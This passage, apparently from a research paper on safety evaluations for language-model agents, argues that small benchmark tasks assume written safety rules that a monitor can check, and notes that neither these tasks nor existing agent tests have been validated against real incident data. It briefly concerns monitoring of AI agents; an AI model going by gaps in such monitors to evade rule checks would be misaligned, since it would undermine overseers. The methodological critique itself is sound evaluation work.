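Incidents in deployed systems would give the most direct evidence of whether these small tasks address the right safety problem. The tasks are built on the assumption that safety rules are written down and that a monitor can check them. If most harmful incidents broke such a rule, better enforcement is the priority and the tasks address the right problem. If most broke no written rule, the tasks leave out the main danger. The tasks have not been validated against incident data, and Li and colleagues found that the existing tests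 for language-model agents have not been either.
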